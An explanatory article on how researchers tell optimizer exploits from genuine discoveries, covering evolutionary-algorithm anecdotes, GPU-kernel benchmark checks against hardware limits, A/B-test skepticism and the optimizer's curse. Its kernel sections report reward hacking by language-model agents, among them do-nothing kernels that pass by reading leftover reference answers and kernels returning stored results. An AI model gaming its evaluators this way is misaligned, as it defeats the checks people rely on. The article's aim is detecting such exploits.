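# How researchers tell optimizer exploits from genuine discoveries

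## What counts as an exploit and what counts as a discovery

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for solutions with a high score. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, copy candidate solutions with small random changes, keep the ones that score best, and repeat, often for hundreds of generations. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, is also an optimizer, as is a language model that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its test results. The score comes from an evaluator, which can be a physics simulator, a test suite, a game, a formula or a second trained model.

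Optimizers sometimes return a result that is far better, or far stranger, than the people running them thought possible. It may be a real solution that nobody had considered, or its score may depend on a flaw in the evaluator, and at first the two can look identical. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, includes two that start the same way and end differently.

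### Two results that looked too good

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, used evolution to write control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer controls how hard the drums brake. A good controller must halt the aircraft near a target distance and always within 335 metres, while keeping the force in the cable under 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration under 2.8 g, and the load on the airframe below its structural limit. It must do this for aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. A simulator ran each program and added up penalties, so a perfect program would score zero.

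Feldt expected a long search, but Lehman and colleagues report that the evolutionary algorithm produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, and that they braked even heavy bombers smoothly. He could find no bug in the algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator, which turned out to be at fault.

Accounts of the fault differ. According to Lehman and colleagues, who also move the system from a runway to an aircraft carrier, the controllers called for so much force that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) instead recalls that the controllers returned "not a number", the special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, and that the simulator then reached its goal without spending any energy. Feldt's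 own account is closer to the event and fits better with the 1998 set-up, where the controllers calculate with floating-point numbers, which do not normally roll over to zero. It could also explain a perfect score, because any "greater than" comparison with not-a-number is false, so a rule like "add a penalty if the force exceeds 360 kilonewtons" would add nothing. On either account, the controllers would have been at best useless on a real runway.

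Feldt traced one simulation, found and fixed the fault, checked the simulator again for similar faults, and started over. The controllers he later published were much less impressive. The best of 80 failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average failed about 1,300.

In the second case, Babak Hodjat was testing EC-Star, a system that spreads evolutionary search over many computers, on a multiplexer problem. In the standard definition, as in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (2014), the input has k address bits and 2^k data bits, and the correct output is the data bit the address points to. EC-Star evolved sets of if-then rules, and some of its solutions seemed to have too few rules to solve the problem. Hodjat's team suspected an exploit, so they ran the small solution on every possible input, expecting to find a bug in the scoring. The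 solution got every input right.

Such a test takes little compute because the 11-bit version of the problem, which researchers later ran on EC-Star in *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023), has only 2^11 = 2,048 inputs.

The explanation turned out to be the order in which the software read the rules. The smallest multiplexer shows how order can save rules. It has one address bit, A, and two data bits, D0 and D1; the output should be D0 when A is 0 and D1 when A is 1. If every rule has to be true on its own, the job takes four of them:

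- if A = 0 and D0 = 1, output 1
- if A = 0 and D0 = 0, output 0
- if A = 1 and D1 = 1, output 1
- if A = 1 and D1 = 0, output 0

Now suppose the software starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Three are enough:

1. if A = 0 and D0 = 1, output 1
2. if A = 1 and D1 = 1, output 1
3. otherwise, output 0

Taken alone, "output 0" is wrong half the time. It works here because the software reaches it only when the first two rules have failed, so it carries an unwritten condition. With eight data bits, relying on rule order in this way cuts 16 rules to 9. EC-Star's rules may not have looked like these, but they were compact for the same reason. A rule count would mislead because, as *Generation of Consistent Sets of Multi-Label Classification Rules* (2020) explains, a reader can analyse one rule in isolation only when the collection has no built-in order.

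### The terms

The intended objective is what the person who set the task wanted. The evaluator measures a stand-in for it, and the two nearly always differ. An exploit is a solution whose high score depends on that difference, like Feldt's first controllers, which scored well only because the simulator mishandled a number. A genuine discovery is a surprising solution that meets the intended objective, like Hodjat's small rule set.

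Researchers can misjudge a result in two ways. A miss is an exploit that passes for a discovery, which is what would have happened if Feldt had accepted his first controllers. If Hodjat had thrown out the small rule set because it seemed obvious that it could not work, he would have raised a false alarm by rejecting a genuine discovery as an exploit or an error. He came fairly close to doing so, since he and his colleagues had already made up their minds about what the test would find.

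The rule set relied on a quirk of the software, but that does not make it an exploit. The software reads the rules in the same order in use as in scoring, and the answers are right. The quirk is part of the system the solution was meant for, so it creates no gap between the evaluator and the goal. It would create one if Hodjat had wanted rules that he could move to software with a different reading order. Dependence on a quirk limits where a solution works. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, worked only on one particular chip. Whether that limit matters depends on where somebody wants to use the solution.

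### Why the score cannot settle it

E(x) is the score that the evaluator gives to a solution x, and V(x) is how well x does what the task-setter wanted. The optimizer maximizes E and has no access to V. Feldt's first controllers and Hodjat's rule set both got the top E score, but V was near zero for the controllers and at its maximum for the rule set. No calculation using E alone can distinguish the controllers from the rule set.

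Collecting more scores from the same evaluator doesn't help much either. Every program in Feldt's population soon used the same fault, so their perfect scores weren't independent evidence. If he had run those controllers through all 10,000 test landings on the faulty simulator, he would most likely have got 10,000 flawless stops. Hodjat's exhaustive test was worth more because the right answer for each input follows from the definition of a multiplexer, so anyone can work it out without trusting the scoring code. Feldt had only the simulator to check how well a controller braked an aircraft, and in 1998 he called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure".

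To tell an exploit from a discovery, someone has to find out how the solution got its score and then ask whether the task-setter would still accept it. The label therefore depends on a person and a purpose. This is partly a weakness, because a task-setter who dislikes an answer can always say afterwards that it wasn't what they meant.

Task-setters also often don't know what they want in enough detail until they see a result that raises the question. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) looked at how 400 evolved brake controllers failed and used the failures to draw up questions for the client. The limit on the force at the aircraft's hook existed only for certain combinations of mass and speed, so one question was whether the client wanted that or a smooth curve. Some controllers were gentler on the pilot but ran out of tape,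 and others did the reverse, so another question was which mattered more. None broke the cable limit, so a third was whether the cable was stronger than it needed to be. Until the client answers, there may be no fact about whether a controller that favours the pilot serves the intended objective, but afterwards there is one, and it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

### A lens 23 metres long

The hardest case in the collection comes from the "monochromatic quartet", a contest problem that the International Lens Design Conference set its participants in 1990. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page from the optics software company Lambda Research, the task was to design the best lens with a focal length of 100 millimetres, a speed of f/3 and a 15-degree field, using four elements of one type of glass. The top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same, and people in the field suspected that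 this was the best design possible.

In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) reported an evolved lens design with a blur spot (the smudge that a point of light leaves in the image) of 0.00167 millimetres, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 millimetres of the best human entry. The design was also 23 metres long, about 230 times its focal length.

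Lehman and colleagues say that one lens in the system was over 20 metres thick, and they classify the story as a case of badly specified goals, in which the solution met the formal specification but was unrealistic. They also say that it beat the earlier designs by a factor of two, which doesn't match the 2007 figures. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) does report an advantage of nearly a factor of two, but for a different lens, a camera lens for a real client. The evolved camera lens met the specification, which capped its length at 44 millimetres, but it lost its advantage when the researchers simulated ordinary manufacturing errors, to which it was up to four times more sensitive than the human design.

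In 2007 Gagné and three colleagues presented the 23-metre lens as a success. They entered it in a competition for machine results that rival human ones, arguing that it beat designs experts had believed to be globally optimal. They openly gave its length in their slides, with an exclamation mark. All four were also among the co-authors of the 2018 collection that presents the lens as absurd.

Both labels can be right, depending on what the lens is for. If someone intends to build it, the design exploits a specification that didn't limit thickness. If the aim is to find the smallest blur spot that the contest rules allow, which is how optimization researchers use the problem, the design is a discovery. For the contest itself, "discovery" seems the better label, because the design broke no rule and the human entrants weren't held to a standard of practicality either. *Monochromatic quartet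 explained* (1992), which describes one solution rooted in photographic and microlithographic lenses, doesn't claim that the solution is practical, since "the problem did not require it to be so".

### Correct, useful, new

Much confusion about surprising results comes from running three questions together.

A result is correct if what the evaluator recorded really happened, or really would. The results for Feldt's first controllers were incorrect because the smooth stops existed only in the simulator's arithmetic. The lens result is correct, since the blur spot really is smaller.

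A correct result can still be an exploit if it doesn't serve the researcher's purpose. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, hoping they would walk, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Lehman and colleagues report no error in the measured speed; the creatures did move that fast as they fell. Checks that look only for faulty measurement will miss this kind of exploit, whereas a better simulator would have prevented Feldt's.

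Whether a result is new is a separate question from the other two. Hodjat's rule set was correct and did its job, but the device behind it is ordinary. *EVOTER* (2022), a related system for evolving rules, puts a default rule at the end of every rule set. The fault in Feldt's simulator, by contrast, was new to him, and it led him to a research programme on using evolution to find bugs in software. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is a fact about the experimenter. A result can surprise the person who ran the search and already be familiar to a specialist in a neighbouring field.

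### Where the stories come from

The organisers of the 2018 collection sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of the digital evolution field. They received 90 submissions, picked 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and made those who wrote the chosen submissions co-authors of the paper. They collected the anecdotes because such stories are rarely published. Researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked, then tell the story at conferences.

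Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four groups: misspecified fitness functions (the scoring rules of evolutionary algorithms), unintended debugging, results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and convergence with biology. The first two groups hold most of the exploits and the third holds legitimate solutions, but the groups describe kinds of surprise and don't exactly match the division between exploits and discoveries. The unintended debugging group, for instance, includes a simulated robot arm whose main motor was disabled by a software bug. The arm still reached its target by whipping its elbow round until the whole robot turned. This behavior exposed the bug, but it was also a valid solution to a harder problem than the one the researchers thought they had set.

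The organisers chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection, so it is weak evidence of how often surprises turn out to be exploits. It is better evidence that such surprises happen, though even first-hand stories change when retold. Feldt and all four lens designers are co-authors of the 2018 paper, yet its versions of the brake and lens stories disagree with what they had written years before.

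## Deciding which results to distrust

Feldt became suspicious because good controllers appeared too soon, and Hodjat because his rule set looked too small. Each then investigated a single result. Nobody can do that for every candidate in a search that scores thousands, so researchers need a quick way to pick out the results worth investigating.

The usual warning signs are a score beyond what physics or mathematics allows, a sudden jump in score, many perfect solutions at once, success out of proportion to effort, and a solution that an expert finds absurd. These are only reasons to check a result more closely, because a genuine discovery can show one too, as Hodjat's rule set did.

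### Faster than the hardware allows

A score that breaks a known limit is the strongest reason to distrust a result, because either the score is false or the limit is wrong. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the swimming creatures Karl Sims evolved moved through simulated water at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator's errors added up when a part moved fast, which in effect gave the creatures free energy. Real swimmers can't create energy, so tracking energy in the simulation would have exposed the fault.

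Researchers have worked out such limits most fully for GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. They now use language models to write faster kernels, and they usually evaluate each kernel by timing it and testing that its output is correct. *KernelBench v0.1*, a benchmark for this task from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, comes with guidance on ruling out impossible run times.

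A kernel has to do a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from the chip's memory. The chip has a peak rate for each, so two divisions give a minimum:

minimum run time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

The formula takes the larger time and not the sum because the chip can calculate and move data simultaneously.

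The lab's example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100, with two bytes per number. Each of the 4096² entries in the answer takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations a second, that takes 0.138 milliseconds. Reading two matrices and writing one moves 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 million, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds therefore can't have done the work in the standard way. The calculation assumes that the chip runs at its peak rate throughout, so the lab advises a closer look even at a kernel that barely reaches the limit.

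Several benchmarks from 2026 build on this limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate it for 235 problems on Nvidia's B200 chip and use it in the score itself. If T is the kernel's run time, T_b the time of an already optimized baseline and T_min the limit, then

score = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min) / (T_b − T_min))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the estimated lower limit on runtime scores 1. With a baseline of 100 and a limit of 50, a kernel with a reported time of 25 would score 2, which is above the scale's maximum. Lin and colleagues treat such a score as a reason to inspect both the kernel and their estimate of the limit.

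Comparing a kernel's runtime with the limit, the shortest time the chip needs, is a better way to spot suspicious results than looking for large speedups. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between how much faster a kernel was than the standard software and how far it remained from the limit. A kernel can be ten times faster than the standard version and still take more than ten times as long as the chip needs, because the standard version may be slow.

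In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), the researchers check run times against the calculation and also give it to a language model that reviews the code, so that the review can take into account how much work a legitimate kernel should do.

### What the limit misses, and when it is wrong

An exploit can stay within the limit. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different family of AI chips, guards against one such exploit, which is passing the computation to an existing library instead of writing a new kernel. The library does the arithmetic at a believable speed, so checking the result against the limit doesn't reveal the exploit.

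Exploits are also harder to spot on small problems. The Stanford lab has seen kernels that do nothing and pass because the checker reads memory that still holds the reference answer, the kind of flaw that inflated the results of Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. Dozens of the original KernelBench problems took only microseconds, so launching a kernel could take longer than running it. Since a kernel that does nothing still has to launch, it may not look impossibly fast on problems that small. The lab has since enlarged the problems. One, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, long enough that an idle kernel would finish implausibly fast.

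The limit can also wrongly flag a legitimate kernel, because it is based on the number of operations in one particular method. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that matrix multiplication can be done with fewer operations than the standard method uses. Applying his method once removes an eighth of the multiplications, which would reduce the 0.138 milliseconds to roughly 0.12. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their software, which uses only the shapes of the inputs and so can't account for a kernel that legitimately saves work when the values are repeated or structured.

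Tasks with trivial answers are hard to classify. Softmax turns n numbers into n fractions that add up to 1, so the average of those fractions is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading its input is always correct and runs faster than any limit calculated from the listed operations. This is an exploit if the task-setter wanted a fast softmax, but a good shortcut if they wanted only the average. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dropped 43 KernelBench tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark, partly because some had answers that reduce to a constant.

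How often these checks flag a result depends heavily on the set-up. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) used a hardware limit, a second bound on plausibility and a scan for suspicious code, which together flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions (about 0.5%) for manual inspection. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for reward hacking, a common name for exploits by AI systems. The two studies used different agents, tasks and checks, and a flagged submission may still turn out to be legitimate.

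### Signs in the search itself

Most tasks have no limit that anyone can calculate, but the way a score arrives can be informative too.

GenProg repairs programs by evolving changes to their code. Lehman and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which candidates scored better the closer their output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly earned perfect scores. The researchers read the code and saw that the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, so the scoring code had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

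Timing can be a strong clue that a result is an exploit. In an evolutionary search, a good solution normally starts with one candidate and spreads over generations as that candidate leaves copies. If unrelated candidates all become perfect together, something they share has probably changed, and the obvious thing they share is the evaluator. A researcher can test this in minutes by re-scoring a candidate that did badly the day before. Simultaneous perfect scores are weaker evidence when the candidates are close relatives, since a genuine solution also spreads that way, and they are very weak evidence on an easy task.

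A sudden rise in one candidate's score is more ambiguous. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures stood about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some got a high score by being tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some very tall creatures then improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole kick its foot off the ground, fall head first and swing the foot into the air. This raised the lowest block a long way without a jump.

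*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs on one type of kernel that sometimes showed speedups of more than 1,000 times. The researchers traced these to a test program that reused its inputs, which let a kernel return a stored answer. The paper treats other speedups of more than 100 times as real, so no one could have told the two kinds apart by size alone.

A high score can also be suspect when the solution seems too simple for the task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, including the information needed to tell the objects apart. The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last. Networks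 that ignored the differences between the objects couldn't have learned to recognise them, which is much stronger evidence of an exploit than a solution that merely looks too small, as Hodjat's did.

### What experts find absurd

William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. Their evolutionary search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search found very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. After a patch, the search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

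Anyone who looked at the carbon structure would have seen the problem, but Marc Schoenauer needed a specialist to find the one in his results. He used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a scoring rule that was standard in geology. The layouts scored very well, and the experimenters were delighted. Then an expert in seismic data looked at the layouts, saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with any experience could accept them.

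In both cases the experts knew something that nobody had included in the score. Their objection is therefore most useful when they can name a specific fault, such as two atoms in the same place. "That can't work" without a reason is much weaker evidence, and is how people come to reject genuine results.

### Twyman's law

Twyman's law is that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. People who run A/B tests use it constantly. In these online experiments, a website shows a different version of a page to each of two random groups of visitors and compares how many click or buy.

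In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Kohavi (2023) recalls invoking the law many times at Microsoft and Airbnb. He estimates from experience that "probably 9 out of 10 times" he and his colleagues found a fault that invalidated the result. He also says that in tens of thousands of experiments he very rarely saw an important measure improve by more than 10%.

Some of these errors are plain luck. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) calculates how often a "statistically significant" win is false. At Airbnb Search, about 8% of ideas worked. At that rate, 80 of 1,000 tested ideas are good, and tests with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect find 64 of them. Of the 920 ideas that don't work, 2.5%, or 23, win by chance. So 23 of 87 wins, or 26.4%, are false. With Microsoft's success rate of 33%, the figure is 5.9%. If the tests are too small and detect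 only 20% of real effects, it rises to 59% for Airbnb Search.

Their main example is a published test in which a new page design raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, from 3 of 82 visitors on the old page to 12 of 75 on the new one. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that a test of this size had only a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, and that the win was 63% likely to be false even assuming Microsoft's success rate. One reader of the online draft objected that the calculation assumes its conclusion, because 80 visitors per page are enough if the real effect is as large as 337%. Kohavi answered that researchers must choose the expected effect before the test, and that effects above 5% are rare. The objection seems right that the calculation depends on huge effects almost never happening, so the case against the result is only as strong as the evidence for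 that assumption.

There is decent evidence for distrusting surprisingly large effects. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, retested a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounded buttons raise clicks by 55%. Their three experiments had between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each and found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them clearly different from zero. Before they had results, they asked practitioners to predict the effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median prediction was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. Kohavi and colleagues also describe a similar test at Wikimedia, where staff thought a 15% drop was too large to believe. An outside statistician found that a bug had put too many visitors, or too much of the data, into one group.

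But a striking result is sometimes right. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a new layout for ad titles, an idea that had been listed as low priority for over six months. A few hours after a developer began testing it, an automatic alert went off because revenue was too high. Such alerts usually mean a bug, but this time, according to Kohavi, the result held up in several repeat experiments.

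### How suspicious to be of a given score

A calculation with invented numbers shows how suspicion should grow with the score. Suppose true gains follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement noise adds another bell curve of the same width. Suppose also that 1% of results are exploits, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

An honest score s is the sum of a gain and some noise, so its standard deviation is √2 and its density is 0.282 × e^(−s²/4). Honest results make up 99% of the total. Exploits contribute 1% × 1/100 = 0.0001 at every score in their range. Therefore

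chance of an exploit = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.279 × e^(−s²/4))

The last column of the table adds the assumption that another 1% of results are real breakthroughs, with scores spread over the same range.

| Score | Chance of an exploit, no breakthroughs | Chance of an exploit, 1% breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 74% | 43% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Without breakthroughs, honest results outnumber exploits by almost 300 to 1 at a score of 3, while exploits outnumber honest results by about 3,000 to 1 at a score of 8. On average, half of an honest score is true gain and half is luck, which is known as the optimizer's curse. If exploits produce no true gain, the expected true gain is therefore about 1.5 at a score of 3, 0.8 at 6 and almost zero at 8. Under these assumptions, the candidate that scored 3 is a better choice than the one that scored 8.

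If some results are breakthroughs, the chance that a result is an exploit levels off at 50% as scores rise, so a score of 80 is exactly as suspicious as a score of 8.

Statisticians know the general version of this as a problem of heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare only slowly; the even spread from 0 to 100 is a crude stand-in for one. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and lists Dawid (1973) among the works that formalized it. Dawid studied what happens to our beliefs as a measurement, the sum of a true value and an error, becomes very large. If the errors have the heavier tail, then under suitable conditions we should end up believing what we believed before the measurement. If the true values have the heavier tail, we should take the measurement almost at face value.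 The example without breakthroughs behaves like the first case, but with breakthroughs the two tails are equally heavy, so neither rule applies.

So whether to distrust an extreme score depends on whether extreme exploits or extreme discoveries are more common in that field. Where a hard limit exists, any score above it must come from an exploit or a mistake about the limit. Where none exists, researchers need data to judge. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) models how companies should test ideas if a few rare successes might account for most of the gains. Its abstract, quoted in the newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, reports "extremely fat tails" in the quality of ideas tested at Microsoft's search engine Bing. This is compatible with Kohavi's experience, because a fat-tailed distribution can consist of many tiny effects and a handful of large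 ones. But it also means that rejecting every striking result at Bing would have eliminated some of the most valuable ones.

Such probabilities are only rough guides in a real search. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed the theory in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and concluded that its results fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. Researchers also rarely know beforehand how often exploits occur.

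A check can be worthwhile even when an exploit is unlikely. If accepting an exploit is a hundred times worse than running a reliable check, the check is worthwhile once the chance of an exploit passes 1%, which in the example without breakthroughs happens at a score of about 3.7. Checking every result above that score would mean checking roughly one in 70 and would catch 96% of the exploits. The rule works this well only because the example gives most exploits enormous scores. If their scores ran from 0 to 10 instead, nearly half would fall below 4.7, where a result is still more likely to be honest than not. Finding exploits with ordinary scores requires checking some ordinary results as well.

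## Scoring the winner again on fresh samples

The easiest way to check a surprising result is to score it again on samples the search didn't use, such as new random seeds, starting positions or test data. A candidate can score well because it is good or because its sample happened to be easy. Luck on one sample doesn't carry over to the next, so a second score helps to tell the two cases apart.

### Why the winner disappoints

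Even with a fair evaluator, whose errors average zero for each candidate, the highest score will be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is also their name for the effect.

A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), gives a short proof. Let w be the winner and b the candidate that is truly best. With E for the score and V for the true value, as before:

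V(w) − E(w) ≤ V(w) − E(b) ≤ V(b) − E(b)

The first step holds because w has the highest score, and the second because b has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since nobody picked b for its score. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so the winner is on average no better than it looked, and worse if noise can ever put the wrong candidate on top.

The error grows with the number of candidates. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all truly worth zero, so any other score is due to noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option scores 0.85 on average. That average rises to about 2.0 with 30 options, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

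The winner's score is less inflated when the candidates really differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average excess is only 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

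Now take 1,000 candidates whose true values also have a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. On average, half of that, 2.3, is the winner's true value, and the rest is noise. The highest true value among the 1,000 averages about 3.2, so noise has usually kept the best candidate from winning as well as inflating the winner's score.

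### Marking a score down

If true values and errors both follow bell curves, a formula gives the expected true value behind a score:

expected true value = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, a score of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3. If the score is an average of n runs, σ²/n replaces σ², so ten runs per candidate would raise the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.91.

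Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every candidate has the same noise, but it can change the winner when the noise differs. For example, a score of 5 with a noise of 2 shrinks to 1.0, while a score of 3 with a noise of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4.

Smith and Winkler call such adjustments "disciplined skepticism". If the assumed spread of true values is right, choosing by shrunken scores eliminates the average disappointment. To estimate the spread, a researcher can score a few candidates many times to get σ², then subtract it from the variance of scores across all candidates to get τ². But people usually assume too wide a spread, as the 2019 post points out, and then some of the bias remains. The formula also assumes that true values follow a bell curve. If they have a heavy tail instead, it will shrink a real breakthrough's score far too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid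 Shrinkage*, by Mudd and colleagues (2025), describes a newer version that performed well in simulations even when its assumptions about sampling and selection did not hold.

Shrinkage only predicts what a second score will be. Where another run is affordable, it is better to measure it.

### Running the check

A chosen candidate's score on fresh samples is unbiased as long as the new errors are independent of the old ones. The researcher chose the winner partly for its luck in the first draw, and independence means that luck doesn't carry over to the second. So the researcher has to fix the candidate before drawing the new samples, and the optimizer must not have trained on them.

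The number of repeats needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. If the winner and a baseline each get n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, each needs about 16σ²/d² runs. That is 16 runs if d equals σ, and 256 if d is a quarter of σ.

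Researchers can also find the number of samples by experiment. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, ran evolved robot controllers 16,384 times each and treated the result as the truth. They then tried smaller numbers and found little gain in accuracy above 512, so they used 512. Earlier work in their field had used 50, a number they describe as arbitrary.

They summarise the 512 runs by the median, which a single extreme run can't distort. But the median can hide frequent failures. If a robot falls over in 40% of its runs, its median run is still one in which it stayed up, so anyone who cares about failures should look at all the runs.

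Re-scoring only the winner gives an unbiased estimate for a candidate that is probably not the best one. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose a researcher can do 200 more runs. Using them all on the winner would show quite precisely that its true score is about 2.3. Giving ten runs each to the top 20, then choosing the one with the best fresh average, would typically find a candidate with a true score close to 3.

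Choosing again from the 20 fresh averages brings back a small optimizer's curse, because the best of them is also partly lucky. Here that average would overstate the candidate's true value by about 0.2. A final set of runs for that one candidate removes this bias, and the score from those runs is the one to report. Averaging in the original score would bring back some of the bias.

In this example, the winner's score falls on average from 4.6 to 2.3 even when nothing is wrong with the search. Since 2.3 is still better than about 99% of the candidates, rejecting the winner because its score halved would be a mistake. The useful comparison is between its fresh score and a fresh score for the baseline.

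### How held-out data loses its value

In machine learning, the fresh sample is usually a held-out set, meaning data that nobody used to build the solution. It stops being fresh once somebody uses it to make a choice. If a researcher tests 50 models on the held-out set and keeps the best, the winner's score on that set tends to overstate its performance, because the same scores were used to select it.

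A search that learns from each score can inflate the winner's score much more, even if it never sees the answers. For example, a search might score 1,000 sets of random guesses on 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions. Each set gets about half right, give or take 1.6 percentage points, so the luckiest gets about 55%. If the search then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, all the sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than not. A majority vote of these sets gets about 79% right. On new questions it would get 50%, because it was built only from random guesses and what their scores revealed about the old answers.

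Benchmark organisers therefore restrict what agents can learn from test data. MLE-bench uses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle to test AI agents that build predictive models. According to *Pro² Agent* (2026), the official MLE-bench leaderboard excludes submissions that used feedback from the test set.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) measures the loss directly. Agents work on 29 research tasks for 24 hours each and can submit as often as they like. Each submission gets a visible validation score, and the organisers also score it on a hidden test if it sets a new validation record. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 worked on speeding up language models, and its hidden score sometimes fell when its validation score reached a new high. Bespoke Labs warn that a gap between the two scores "alone does not prove overfitting". The hidden test may simply be harder. A gap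 that widens as the search goes on is better evidence, because a fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't grow.

### Evolved robots that were mostly lucky

Flageat and Cully study MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions. It sorts them into a grid by how they behave and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell. Their experiments use 1,024 cells, and the optimizer's curse applies separately in each. Ordinary MAP-Elites scores each solution only once, so a solution with a lucky score keeps its cell until a better or luckier one arrives.

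*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a one-legged hopping robot whose recorded score of 2,648.31 was the best in its collection. When the researchers ran the robot again, it hopped forward a few steps and fell down. They suggest that the high score came from a single good run.

To measure this kind of loss, Flageat and Cully re-scored every solution in the final grid and built a corrected grid from the results. They tested four simulated robots, running each algorithm ten times per setting. Ordinary MAP-Elites consistently lost the largest share of its recorded score. On one of the four robots, a two-legged walker, but not on the others, its corrected score was even lower than that of a version that only generated random solutions. Flageat and Cully attribute this to MAP-Elites trying close relatives of a good solution until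 one of them has a lucky run.

Scoring every new candidate several times can help, but it uses up runs that could have tested other candidates. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) found that ten runs per candidate significantly reduced the loss on every task. However, with 1,024 runs per generation, eight runs each leaves room for only 128 new candidates. When Flageat and Cully gave all methods the same number of runs, repeated scoring did surprisingly badly, and when that number was smallest, it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. They think it rejects unreliable early solutions that could have led to good ones.

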